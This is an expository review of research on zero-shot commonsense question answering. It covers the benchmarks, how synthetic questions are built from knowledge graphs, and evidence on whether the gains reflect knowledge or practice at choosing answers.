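# Do Zero-Shot Question-Answering Models Have General Common Sense, or Only Skill at Answering Questions?

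## What is zero-shot question answering, and why is its common sense in doubt?

Commonsense knowledge is the everyday knowledge of objects, events and people that speakers leave unstated because they assume everyone has it. On hearing that Alice let Bob stand in front of her at a concert, most people conclude that Alice is taller than Bob, because they know that both want to see the stage and that a tall person in front blocks the view. Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* to introduce their work on language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict missing or following words. Common sense is hard for these programs to learn because people seldom write down what everybody knows, so much of it is rare in the text they learn from.

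Researchers usually measure a model's common sense with a multiple-choice benchmark, a fixed set of questions that each have one right answer and one or more wrong ones, called distractors. The score is the percentage of questions the model answers correctly. Research on whether these scores reflect any ability beyond answering the benchmark's own questions relies mainly on five benchmarks, all from 2018 and 2019.

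### Five benchmarks and the knowledge they need

*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,247 questions built from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph that stores facts as triples of head, relation and tail, such as (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier). A crowd worker saw one concept, such as river, and three others that ConceptNet links to it by the same relation, such as waterfall, bridge and valley. The worker wrote a question that only one of the three would answer. One question asks where on a river a person could hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day. The options are waterfall, bridge, valley, pebble and mountain. Choosing "waterfall" requires knowing that water comes down from above there, that an upright cup is open at the top, and that a sunny day rules out rain.

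*SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) contains about 38,000 questions about people's motives, feelings and likely next actions. Its construction started from ATOMIC, a knowledge graph of the causes and effects of about 24,000 short events. In one question, Alex has spilled the food she just prepared all over the floor, and the reader must choose whether she will want to taste it, mop up, or run around in the mess. Answering correctly requires knowing that people want to clean a dirty floor and do not eat from it.

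Each PhysicalIQA question gives a practical goal and two possible ways of reaching it. In one example from *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), the goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the choices are to blow into a tin can or into a trash bag and then tie it with a rubber band. The trash bag is right because it is soft and swells with air, while a can is rigid. About 60% of the solution pairs in the dataset differ by only a word or two.

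A WinoGrande question is a sentence with a blank and two candidates to fill it. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so one of them had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, if the reader assumes that school starts at the same time for both. Changing "less" to "more" makes the answer Samuel. Since the two versions share nearly all their words, a model that relies on which words tend to occur together should get at least one of them wrong.

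In the last benchmark, abductive NLI (natural language inference), a model reads the beginning and end of a story and chooses between two explanations of what happened in between. In an example from *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), Carl goes to the store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. Either the cashier was rude, or the store had only corn tortillas. A rude cashier would more often explain a random shopper's frustration, so choosing the tortillas requires connecting Carl's frustration with his errand.

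All five were easy for people and hard for the models of the day:

| Benchmark | Options | Score by guessing (%) | Human score (%) | Best model at launch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 20 | 88.9 | 55.9 |
| SocialIQA | 3 | 33 | 84.4 | 64.5 |
| PhysicalIQA | 2 | 50 | 94.9 | 77.1 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50 | 94.0 | 79.1 |
| Abductive NLI | 2 | 50 | 91.4 | 68.9 |

### Why researchers turned to zero-shot tests

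The models in the last column were all fine-tuned, which means that a general language model was trained further on solved examples from the benchmark itself. SocialIQA supplies 33,410 such examples. By August 2020, the best fine-tuned systems scored 83.2% on SocialIQA, 90.1% on PhysicalIQA and 87.3% on abductive NLI, according to leaderboard figures collected in *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (Kejriwal and Shen, 2020). Each figure is within five points of the human score.

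Few researchers took this as proof of common sense. Models had earlier reached about 90% on variants of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written pronoun puzzles, and Sakaguchi and colleagues created WinoGrande to find out whether the models understood the puzzles or exploited accidental patterns in them. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that UNICORN, a system trained on several commonsense benchmarks, later scored 91.2% on WinoGrande "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning".

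Kejriwal and Shen put the suspicion to a direct test. If fine-tuning on one commonsense benchmark teaches common sense, the resulting model should do nearly as well on another. They took a system built on RoBERTa, a widely used language model, trained a copy on each of five benchmarks and tested every copy on all five. Three were SocialIQA, PhysicalIQA and abductive NLI. The other two were HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sentence that comes next, and CycIC, a broad set of mostly five-option questions. They measured the loss as

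$$\text{loss} = \frac{A_{\text{own}} - A_{\text{other}}}{A_{\text{own}}}$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ is accuracy on a benchmark after training on that benchmark, and $A_{\text{other}}$ is accuracy on it after training on a different one. Every swap cost accuracy. The loss ran from 7% (trained on abductive NLI, tested on PhysicalIQA) to 57% (trained on HellaSwag, tested on CycIC).

The measure understates some of the damage because it doesn't account for guessing. On PhysicalIQA, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 70.2%, but guessing alone would get half the questions right. The model therefore lost about a fifth of its accuracy above chance. On CycIC, where guessing yields roughly 20%, it lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance. Still, the models stayed above chance, and Kejriwal and Shen accept that the models had learned something. Part of the loss may also come from unfamiliar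 question formats, since a model trained only to choose between two hypotheses about a story must now choose among five short answers.

Results like these made zero-shot evaluation attractive, because it tests a model on a benchmark without training it on that benchmark's own examples. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering*, recommended it as a better measure of general reasoning because they worried that models were fitting individual datasets. Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, wrote that fine-tuning had "largely solved" the benchmarks, but found that it also led to overfitting and to weak performance on answers the model had not seen in training.

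A model with no question-answering training at all can still take a multiple-choice test. The researcher joins the question to each option in turn, so that Alex's accident becomes one text ending in "Alex wanted to mop up" and another ending in "Alex wanted to taste the food". For a text of $n$ words or word pieces, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to the $k$-th one, given those before it. The text's score is then

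$$\text{score} = -\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

The score is low when the model assigns each word a high probability given the words before it, and the option with the lowest score is the model's answer. When Shwartz and colleagues tried this, their best untuned model reached 41.1% on SocialIQA and 54.8% on WinoGrande, not far above guessing. They improved several results by having models generate background facts first. But human judges found many of the facts that had led to right answers unhelpful or even false, so a right answer didn't guarantee sound reasoning.

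Ma and colleagues (2020) instead trained models on synthetic questions, which a program makes from knowledge graphs, and then tested them on the five benchmarks. By 2022, the best model of this kind averaged 71.9%, compared with 81.7% for the same model after fine-tuning on each benchmark (Zhang, Ilievski and colleagues, 2022, *A Study of Zero-shot Adaptation with Commonsense Knowledge*).

### The question of 2022

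As the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned models narrowed, Zhang and colleagues applied an old suspicion to their own models. They asked whether zero-shot models can generalise across kinds of knowledge and question settings, or have "merely learned how to answer questions statistically".

A zero-shot test removes the benchmark's own examples from training, but the training material can still resemble the test. The synthetic questions are multiple-choice, like those in the test. Two of the five benchmarks also have high domain overlap with the training material, meaning that they draw on the same knowledge source. CommonsenseQA comes from ConceptNet and SocialIQA from ATOMIC, and the synthetic questions come from both. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed moving to more realistic tasks that depend on common sense. They suggested story understanding, dialogue, text-based games played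 by typing commands, questions about images, and embodied question answering, in which an agent has to explore a simulated building to find the answer. Earlier work on these tasks had assumed training data for each one, and nobody had thoroughly tried zero-shot models on them.

Their wording offers two answers, but it helps to keep three apart.

One possibility is that the models have general common sense. A model that has learned what people do about spilled food can use that information in any task where it is relevant, such as continuing a story about Alex, advising Alex in a conversation, or fetching the mop in a text game. If the model learned this from synthetic questions, training on them should improve its performance on all of these tasks.

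The model may also have real knowledge that it can use only in question format. Such a model would pick "mop up" from a list of three options, then write a story in which Alex walks off through the mess. It would do badly on a new task without answer options, but do well once someone rewrote the task as a multiple-choice question. Success on another question-answering benchmark is therefore not evidence against this hypothesis.

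The third possibility is that the model relies on statistical cues, finding the right option through regularities in the wording rather than through knowledge. If so, its performance on a new task should fall to chance unless the same cues are present, and recasting the task as a question should not help. The model should also be able to answer without seeing the question, and to some extent it can. When Sap and colleagues hid both the situation and the question from a fine-tuned model, it still chose the right SocialIQA answer 45.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 66.0% when it could see everything. Cues may therefore explain only part of the full score, and a single model may well use knowledge for some answers and cues for others.

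A poor result on a new task does not by itself rule out general common sense. An agent may fail to answer a question about a kitchen because it cannot find the kitchen, even if it knows where people keep milk.

### Three kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied the problem in three ways, and the results are easy to confuse. Two of these are training transfer and within-model comparison. In training transfer, researchers train a model on one task and measure the change on another, as Kejriwal and Shen did. This shows whether learning to answer questions causes improvement elsewhere. In a within-model comparison, researchers give one model two tasks that need the same knowledge, such as a question about a mop and a story that depends on the same fact. This shows whether the model can use knowledge in one task that it evidently has in another, so it is the natural test for knowledge that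 works only in question format.

Score prediction means checking, across many models, whether those that score high on one task also score high on another. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this with 23 models, four commonsense benchmarks and eight other tasks, including tracking a character's false beliefs and recognising indirect requests. They tested for criterion validity, the degree to which a test score predicts performance on an outside task that needs the same ability, and found it consistently for only a few of the eight tasks. Anyone choosing between models needs this kind of evidence, but it reveals little about causes. Larger models tend to be better at everything, so two scores can rise together even if the tasks don't draw on the same knowledge. Gevers and Daelemans therefore also controlled for model size and for scores on tests unrelated to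 common sense. However, they scored all eight tasks as multiple choice, so even a perfect correlation could not have distinguished general common sense from knowledge tied to the question format.

The three can therefore differ without any being wrong. For example, training a model on questions might not improve its stories, even if the models that answer questions best might also write the best stories because they are the largest.

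### What "zero-shot" means now

Between 2020 and 2022, zero-shot commonsense models were usually small. The version of RoBERTa that Zhang and colleagues used has 355 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and their largest model had 2.85 billion. They adapted each model once on synthetic questions and then tested it unchanged. "Zero-shot" meant that the training included no examples from the benchmark.

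Today "zero-shot" usually means that the prompt contains no solved examples. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports "0-shot" accuracy on PhysicalIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande and "25-shot" accuracy on a set of science questions, where the number is how many solved examples the model sees just before the question. The number does not reflect what the model saw in training. The models have also changed. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of physical common sense in more than 100 languages, evaluates general-purpose systems such as GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, and lets them reason at some length before answering. A general model's training data may include many benchmark-like questions, or the benchmark itself. Gevers and Daelemans list such contamination as a known threat to benchmark scores. A model can therefore be called zero-shot today even after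 the kind of practice that researchers in 2020 wanted to exclude.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a model named Jev scored 91.4% on WinoGrande, 88.2% on CommonsenseQA and 83.9% on abductive NLI. The first two are within three points of the human scores, and the last is 7.5 points short. Small models with public weights and no training as assistants remain well behind, at roughly 61% to 71% on WinoGrande and 76% to 82% on PhysicalIQA, according to *Think Twice* (2026). *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4, with solved examples in its prompt, at 87.5% on WinoGrande. Jev's WinoGrande score is almost identical to UNICORN's 91.2%, which had not convinced researchers in 2022 that the model had general common sense.

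The change also affects what researchers can find out. They wrote the synthetic questions for RoBERTa themselves and could compare the same model before and after training on them. Outsiders have no earlier version of a closed commercial system to compare, so they are left with within-model comparisons and score prediction. Researchers can still train models with public weights further, but a model that has already seen thousands of similar questions probably has less to learn from a new batch. The small models of 2020 to 2022 look weak now, but they are still easier to use for studying what a model learns from practice at answering questions.

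## What does a model learn from artificial commonsense questions?

Later zero-shot systems make synthetic questions in mostly the same way as the program of Ma and colleagues (2020). The details of this method determine what a model can learn from the questions besides the facts.

### Turning a fact into a question

The program draws on a collection of about six million facts that *CSKG* (Ilievski, Szekely and Zhang, 2020) merged from seven older sources. These include ATOMIC, ConceptNet, WordNet (a database of word meanings), Wikidata (a general database that volunteers edit), and Visual Genome (which describes the objects in images).

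A template turns the triple (losing weight, UsedFor, being healthier) into the sentence "losing weight is for being healthier". The program then removes the tail, "being healthier", which becomes the right answer, and keeps "losing weight is for" as the question. It skips any triple whose head and tail share a word, since a model could answer the resulting question by matching words.

The distractors are the tails of other triples, and each has to pass three tests:

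- The other triple must have the same relation. This excludes "change appearance", from (gaining weight, CausesDesire, change appearance), which answers a different sort of question.
- Its head must share no content word with the head of the original. This excludes "feeling better" when it comes from (losing weight, UsedFor, feeling better).
- The graph must not contain the tail as another right answer. This excludes "feeling better" even when it comes from (relaxing, UsedFor, feeling better), because the graph also links it to losing weight.

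The program picks two of the remaining tails at random. In this case it picked "embedded software" and "buying things in store".

ATOMIC's facts are about an unnamed PersonX, whom the program gives a random gender-neutral name. One question begins "Robin takes the fifth" and offers three possible answers for what Robin wanted as a result: to go to the cinema, to withhold information, or to hear what they think.

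Ma and colleagues made about 535,000 training questions from ATOMIC and 157,000 from ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata together, with extra distractors from Visual Genome. They left out the ATOMIC facts behind SocialIQA's development and test questions so that a model could not memorise them. For the ConceptNet set, they held back a random 5% of the questions, which does not keep the facts behind CommonsenseQA out of training.

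Many of the questions are poor. The third test can only catch right answers that the graph contains, and no graph of common sense is complete. One question reads "A person can", with the options "cost several thousand dollars", "express boredom" and "check the snow level". When researchers answered a sample of 100 questions, they agreed with the program's answer on 78.0% of those from ATOMIC and 80.7% of the others. In *CAR* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023), experts checked ATOMIC questions and found that 45.7% had a distractor that could also be right. For example, "have a drink" is a distractor in a question about what somebody wants after a football game.

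### A loss that compares the options

RoBERTa never sees the options side by side. As with an untrained model, the question joined to each option gets its own score. But RoBERTa can use the words on both sides of a gap, so the researchers hide one word at a time and record the probability that the model gives to the hidden word, based on all the others. For a text of $n$ words or word pieces $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the score is the average

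$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid \text{all the other words})$$

The model's answer is the option with the highest $S$, because this score, unlike the earlier one, has no minus sign.

Training minimises the margin loss

$$L = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \neq y} \max(0,\ \eta - S_y + S_i)$$

where $m$ is the number of options, $S_y$ is the score of the right answer, $S_i$ is the score of a distractor, and $\eta$ is the margin, the lead that the right answer should have over every distractor. The signs follow Zhang and colleagues. Ma and colleagues print the same loss but define $S$ so that lower is better, and taken literally that combination would train a model to prefer wrong answers.

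Suppose that the right answer, "being healthier", scores −2.1, "buying things in store" scores −2.5 and "embedded software" scores −3.6, with $\eta = 1$ and $m = 3$. "Buying things in store" is only 0.4 behind the right answer, so it adds $1 + 2.1 - 2.5 = 0.6$ to the sum. "Embedded software" is 1.5 behind, so its term would be $1 + 2.1 - 3.6 = -0.5$, which the maximum turns into 0. The loss is therefore $0.6/3 = 0.2$. The model already scores the right answer highest, but training will still adjust it to widen the lead over "buying things in store".

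When the model already answers a question with a lead of at least $\eta$ over each distractor, the loss is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so anything that separates right tails from wrong ones will reduce it. That could be the fact in the triple or some regularity in how the program picks distractors.

Ma and colleagues adjusted all of the model's parameters in a single pass through the questions. They added no new layer for choosing answers, so the trained model answers benchmark questions using the same scoring procedure as in training.

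### How much the training gained

The table gives the accuracy in percent of RoBERTa-large after different kinds of training. "Other graphs" means ConceptNet, WordNet and Wikidata.

| Further training | Abductive NLI | CommonsenseQA | PhysicalIQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5 | 45.0 | 67.6 | 47.3 | 57.5 |
| ATOMIC, plain text | 62.9 | 43.8 | 65.8 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
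| ATOMIC, questions | 70.8 | 64.2 | 72.1 | 63.1 | 59.6 |
| Other graphs, plain text | 65.3 | 57.3 | 67.2 | 49.3 | 59.4 |
| Other graphs, questions | 70.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 54.8 | 59.4 |
| All questions | 70.5 | 67.4 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| The benchmark's own examples | 85.6 | 78.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.3 |

Training on all the synthetic questions raised the model's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 45.0% to 67.4%, two thirds of the way to the 78.5% it reaches after supervised training on real CommonsenseQA questions. On WinoGrande, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.9%, about a sixth of the way to the supervised score of 79.3%. These gains can't show whether the model would also understand a story better.

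The gains depend heavily on the model. GPT-2 Large, which processes text only from left to right, improved from 41.4% to 48.6% on CommonsenseQA after training on the same artificial questions, but did not improve on PhysicalIQA.

### Facts or practice at choosing?

The plain-text rows come from an experiment that tested whether the facts or the question format produced the gains. Ma and colleagues joined each question to its right answer, left out the distractors, and trained RoBERTa to fill in hidden words, as in its original training. Trained this way on the ATOMIC facts, the model scored 43.8% on CommonsenseQA, slightly less than before this training. It scored 64.2% when trained to rank the same facts against distractors.

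The training objective changed along with the format, so the format may not explain the whole difference between the two models. One model learned to predict hidden words, while the other learned to rank a right option above wrong ones, which is the same task as in the benchmarks. The distractors also provide information about what is not an answer. And the plain-text training seems to have harmed the model rather than merely failed to teach it anything, since accuracy fell on four of the five benchmarks.

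Training on the other graphs' facts as plain text raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 45.0% to 57.3%, over half of the gain from training to rank them. Training on ATOMIC's facts this way raised SocialIQA accuracy by 6.6 points. So a model can learn something useful from the bare facts, at least when the benchmark comes from the same graph.

Plain text cannot explain the 19-point rise on CommonsenseQA after training on ATOMIC questions. ATOMIC is about events and people's reactions to them, while CommonsenseQA is mostly about the properties of things. Either ATOMIC contains much of the knowledge that CommonsenseQA tests, or the practice helped RoBERTa use knowledge it already had.

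Results for DeBERTa-v3-large, a newer model of similar size, favour the second explanation. Wang and colleagues (2023) list its scores before training on ATOMIC questions as 25.4% on CommonsenseQA and 44.8% on PhysicalIQA, where guessing gets 50%. After the training, it scored 67.0% and 78.0%. Half a million questions about social events are unlikely to have taught it physical knowledge, such as how to make an outdoor pillow. It had probably learned a good deal of this from its original training text, but the probabilities it gave to whole sentences were a bad guide to that knowledge until the ATOMIC training corrected them. Dou and Peng (2022) reached a similar view in *Zero-Shot Commonsense Question Answering with Cloze Translation and Consistency Optimization*. They reworded benchmark questions as sentences with a blank, which better brought out knowledge already in the model. Combining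 this method with training on a knowledge base improved results further, so the training alone had not brought out everything the model knew.

Still, the content of the questions matters. In *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge*, Ilievski, Oltramari and colleagues (2021) sorted the questions into 12 groups by kind of knowledge and trained a separate copy of RoBERTa-large on each, keeping the format and loss the same. The copy trained on about 64,000 questions about what things are for scored 67.4% on CommonsenseQA, slightly more than a copy trained on all the groups together. The copy trained on about 108,000 vocabulary questions, such as which word derives from which, scored only 49.9%.

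That contrast exaggerates the role of content. Untrained RoBERTa answered 90.1% of the vocabulary questions correctly, and under the margin loss a model learns neither facts nor how to compare options from easy questions. It is fairer to compare groups of equal difficulty. Untrained RoBERTa got 67.9% of the questions on uses right and 67.5% of those on parts and wholes. Training on parts and wholes raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA to 63.0%. The choice between these two groups changed accuracy by about 4 points, while training on either one raised it by at least 18.

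The kind of knowledge mattered more on SocialIQA. Training on questions about the order of events raised accuracy from 47.3% to 62.6%, while training on questions about how things are used raised it to 54.8%. Accuracy on SocialIQA questions about a person's intentions improved very little unless the training covered desires and goals. If the model had learned only how to choose an answer, its accuracy should have improved more evenly.

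### What happens when the questions are wrong

If the facts matter, training on false ones should lower a model's scores. Wang and colleagues found some evidence on this while looking for ways to enlarge ATOMIC. They made variants of its events with five automatic methods, such as random edits and synonym substitution, and experts found only 5% to 14% of the resulting facts plausible. They then trained DeBERTa on the original facts and the variants together. With four of the five methods, adding these mostly false facts lowered the score on any benchmark by at most 3.5 points. With the fifth, in which another language model chose the replacement words, the WinoGrande score fell from 76.0% to 61.0%.

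So the training can still work when much of the data is nonsense. But the data also included true facts, which may have been enough on their own. Training only on false facts, with everything else unchanged, would be a much better control.

Bad distractors do more harm. Ma and colleagues suspected that random distractors were too easy and tried three harder kinds. The first were similar in meaning to the right answer, up to a limit meant to exclude paraphrases. Models trained with these did about as well as those trained with random ones. With the second kind, which were similar to the question, the ATOMIC-trained model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 55.6% on CommonsenseQA and from 63.1% to 51.6% on SocialIQA. The third kind were random, but a filter removed the questions that were easy for a model. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA then dropped to 46.4%, hardly better than with no training.

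Ma and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to unfair questions. A question with two right answers is hard for any model, so a filter for hard questions keeps it. They attribute the poor results from distractors that resemble the question to a shortcut. If the wrong options always resemble the question, a model can reduce its loss by picking the option that resembles it least, a habit that is useless on a real benchmark. The underlying facts and the loss function had not changed, so a model that had learned only the facts would have lost little accuracy. But on abductive NLI, where the options are whole hypotheses about a story, the model lost no accuracy. What it learned from the distractors mattered most on the benchmarks with short answers, which look most like the synthetic questions.

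### Why a twentieth of the questions was enough

If the model learned a new fact from each question, training it on more questions should keep helping. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training on random samples of different sizes. RoBERTa-large did best with 5% of the questions, averaging 66.8% over the five benchmarks. The earlier model that Ma and colleagues had trained on their full set had the same average.

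A small random sample leaves out most of the facts, so RoBERTa's improvement cannot depend on training on the fact needed to answer each benchmark question. Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the words in PhysicalIQA's answers overlapped with those in the training questions, and found no clear relation between this overlap and accuracy.

T5-3b, their largest model, behaved differently. Its average rose by around 7% when the sample grew from 5% to 33% of the questions, then levelled off. This could be because a bigger model has room for more facts. Another possible explanation, which the researchers consider for T5 in general, is that T5 had to learn a new task. RoBERTa's practice resembled its original training, since both involve predicting hidden words, but T5 had to learn to read an option and output "true" or "false", which may take more examples.

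In the same study, the researchers trained T5-large, a medium-sized version, on the 5% of questions for which its confidence in the official answer had stayed lowest. It then scored 7.7% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gets 20%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 61.9%. A model can score that far below chance only if it has some information about which option is right and uses it the wrong way round. Presumably many of the low-confidence questions had a distractor that was better than the official answer, so the model learned to avoid the sensible option. Practice at choosing answers can thus change how a model uses what it knows, or the cues it has found, without adding much to either.

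### Did the gains come from shared knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from synthetic questions came on benchmarks with low domain overlap, and they take this as a sign of strong generalisation. If it were true, it would be good evidence for general common sense. Their own results for RoBERTa-large point the other way:

| Domain overlap | Benchmarks | Untrained (%) | Synthetic questions (%) | Gain (points) | Supervised (%) |
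|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Abductive NLI, WinoGrande, PhysicalIQA | 63.5 | 68.0 | 4.5 | 81.4 |
| High | SocialIQA, CommonsenseQA | 46.1 | 65.0 | 18.9 | 77.5 |

The low-overlap benchmarks have only two options per question, so the model started with a higher score and had less to gain. The conclusion still holds after correcting for this. Synthetic questions closed three fifths of the gap between the untrained and the supervised model on the high-overlap benchmarks, but only a quarter of it on the low-overlap ones.

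The researchers base their claim on T5-3b, which beat the best earlier system by 6.8 points on the low-overlap benchmarks and by only 2.3 on the high-overlap ones. That earlier system was RoBERTa-large, a model about an eighth of the size, so the comparison mixes the effect of the questions with the effect of a bigger model. Zhang and colleagues credit T5-3b's lead largely to its capacity. Isolating the effect of the questions would require T5-3b's scores from before the training, which their table of results omits.

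But shared knowledge does not explain the whole difference between 4.5 and 18.9 points. The first table allows a rough check, because each set of questions matches only one of the two high-overlap benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, questions from the matching graphs gave 67.9% and ATOMIC questions gave 64.2%, a difference of under 4 points. On SocialIQA, which ATOMIC matches, ATOMIC questions gave 63.1% and the others gave 54.8%, a difference of about 8 points. Even questions from non-matching graphs produced most of the gain on CommonsenseQA and nearly half of the gain on SocialIQA.

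Like the synthetic questions, the two benchmarks also offer short answers that differ plainly from one another. Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of this by dividing PhysicalIQA's questions into quarters by how many words the two options shared. Training improved RoBERTa by nearly 10 points on the quarter with the least overlap, but made practically no difference on the quarter with the most. The researchers find this unsurprising, because the program had never produced questions with overlapping answers. Overlap may also explain why training helped so little on WinoGrande, where the two options yield sentences that differ only in the name or noun in the blank. T5-3b did improve on questions with similar options, so the limit is not the same for every model.

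### What fine-tuning can absorb

All of these experiments adjust every parameter of the model, which also affects what it learns. Ma and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of adapting a model to a task. Full fine-tuning changes all the parameters. Prefix-tuning keeps them fixed and trains a small set of additional parameters that influence the model's output. Autoprompt also keeps the model fixed and only searches for a few extra words to add to the input, so it can teach the model few, if any, facts.

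The researchers used real training data instead of synthetic questions, and models that had to write their answers. One task was ProtoQA, which asks about typical situations and compares a model's list of answers with those of 100 people. To separate the effects of content and task structure, they removed every training example whose answers shared a word with the test answers. The model did far worse after fine-tuning on the remaining examples than on the full set. The drop was smaller with prefix-tuning, and there was almost no drop with Autoprompt. In the reverse experiment, they kept only the training questions most similar to the test questions. Fine-tuning on this subset, well under half of the data, worked as well as fine-tuning on all of it.

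Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model content as well as structure, but that content does not always amount to knowledge. The model had learned "cauliflower" as an answer to a question about vegetables that people like to steam. It gave the same answer when asked for a vegetable as large as your head, and happened to be right. The researchers rewrote 30 questions so that small changes in wording called for different answers. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 42.3%, and 44.7% of its answers repeated those it had given to the original questions. Prefix-tuning, which leaves the original parameters unchanged, led to exactly as many repeats. The researchers acknowledge that accuracy may have fallen partly because the new questions were more unusual.

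In the second task, CommonGen, the model writes a sentence that contains a few given concepts. As a control, the researchers compared two training sets of equal size, one random and one with as little overlap with the test concepts as possible. They used BLEU to measure how closely the sentences matched human-written ones. The fine-tuned model scored 2.6 points lower with the low-overlap set than with the random one, and the prefix-tuned model scored 0.6 points lower. Writing from given words evidently depends less on remembered answers, but the ranking of the methods was the same.

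### Better questions since 2022

If faulty questions held the early models back, better ones should help. In the *CAR* system, Wang and colleagues added a stricter test for distractors. For example, "have a drink", taken from a fact about a casino, can no longer be used as a wrong answer to a question about a bar, because both are places of entertainment. They also added abstract versions of the facts, such as one in which a football game becomes "a tiring event". With both changes, the share of questions with a distractor that could also be right fell from 45.7% to 22.7%.

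*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used two large language models to produce new facts in bulk. ChatGPT generalized an event, for example from exercising in a gym to a healthy lifestyle, and Llama 2 then generated a new instance of that concept, such as a balanced diet. The method yielded about 6.2 million facts before filtering. Llama 2's training data included some of the benchmarks, so the researchers checked whether the new facts repeated the test questions. For the question-answering benchmarks, about 5% came close to doing so.

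Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning over Machine Imagination*, kept the margin loss but gave the model a computer-generated picture of the situation in each question. They also added existing questions about real images, so their training data were no longer purely synthetic.

All three groups used DeBERTa-v3-large, which makes the steps easy to compare:

| Training of DeBERTa-v3-large | Average over the five benchmarks (%) |
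|---|---|
| None | 45.6 |
| Original ATOMIC questions | 71.8 |
| The same facts with stricter distractors | 73.3 |
| Abstract facts added | 73.9 |
| Facts from ChatGPT and Llama 2 added | 75.1 |
| Generated pictures and real-image questions added | 76.0 |

Training on the original artificial questions raised scores by 26 points over no training. Later changes have added about 4 more, and the largest of these gains came from fixing the wrong answer choices, not from new knowledge. This is what we would expect if the training mostly teaches a model to compare options. It isn't proof, because the remaining questions may be harder, and the later systems did improve on benchmarks as different as abductive NLI and CommonsenseQA.

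Researchers still train models on synthetic questions. *Enhancing Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning by Integrating Visual Knowledge via Machine Imagination* (2026) starts from such questions and generates a picture for each. However, this approach no longer produces the highest scores. The picture-based system from 2024 reached 74.0% on CommonsenseQA, about 14 points below the general-purpose model Jev.

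### Reading against ranking in 2026

In the most recent comparison of facts with practice, *What Survives a Loop?* (November 2026), Peng and Decker investigated whether the answer depends on how a model processes text. An encoder, such as RoBERTa, processes a whole text at once, so it can interpret the question in light of the option. A decoder, such as GPT-2, works from left to right and has already processed the question when it reaches the option. Most of today's large language models are decoders.

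The researchers trained eight small models of their own, four of each type, and added six well-known older ones. Every model finished with supervised training on 8,500 real CommonsenseQA questions, so this was not a zero-shot test. Some copies had only this training, while others were first trained on definitions and example sentences for the concepts in the questions, on ranking the right tail of a fact above four wrong ones, or on both in turn.

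Ranking helped all 14 models. GPT-2 gained the most, going from 31.8% to 49.8%. Reading definitions helped all four of the researchers' own encoders but made three of their four decoders worse. Ranking beat reading for every model except one of the small encoders.

This agrees with the plain-text comparison of 2020 and extends it to decoders, but it has similar weaknesses. The definitions and the ranked facts contained different information. Ranking also gave the models extra practice at the task they were tested on. Each setting was run only once, and the smallest gain, 0.17 percentage points, amounts to two questions out of 1,241.

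RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of the model in the earlier experiments, gained only 2.6 points from ranking when it was then trained on real questions. RoBERTa-large had gained about 20 points from synthetic questions without any real ones. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but a likely reason for the smaller gain is that real questions teach a model much of the same thing.

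## Do gains carry over from one question-answering benchmark to another?

A program writes synthetic questions, so a model trained on them may learn the program's patterns along with the facts. Questions written by people are more varied, so training on them should transfer better to other benchmarks. Studies of this transfer can seem to disagree because they use different baselines. Suppose a model is trained on one benchmark and tested on another. Some studies compare it with a model trained on the second benchmark and report a loss. Others compare it with a model not trained on questions at all and report a gain. Both results can hold for the same model if its score falls between the two baselines.

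### What a swap costs

In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari (2020) studied reading comprehension, where a model gets a passage and must either pick out the words that answer a question or report that the passage has no answer. They fine-tuned a separate copy of BERT, a predecessor of RoBERTa, on each of five datasets and tested every copy on all five. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for an answer such as "Charles III" when the official answer is "King Charles III".

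| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

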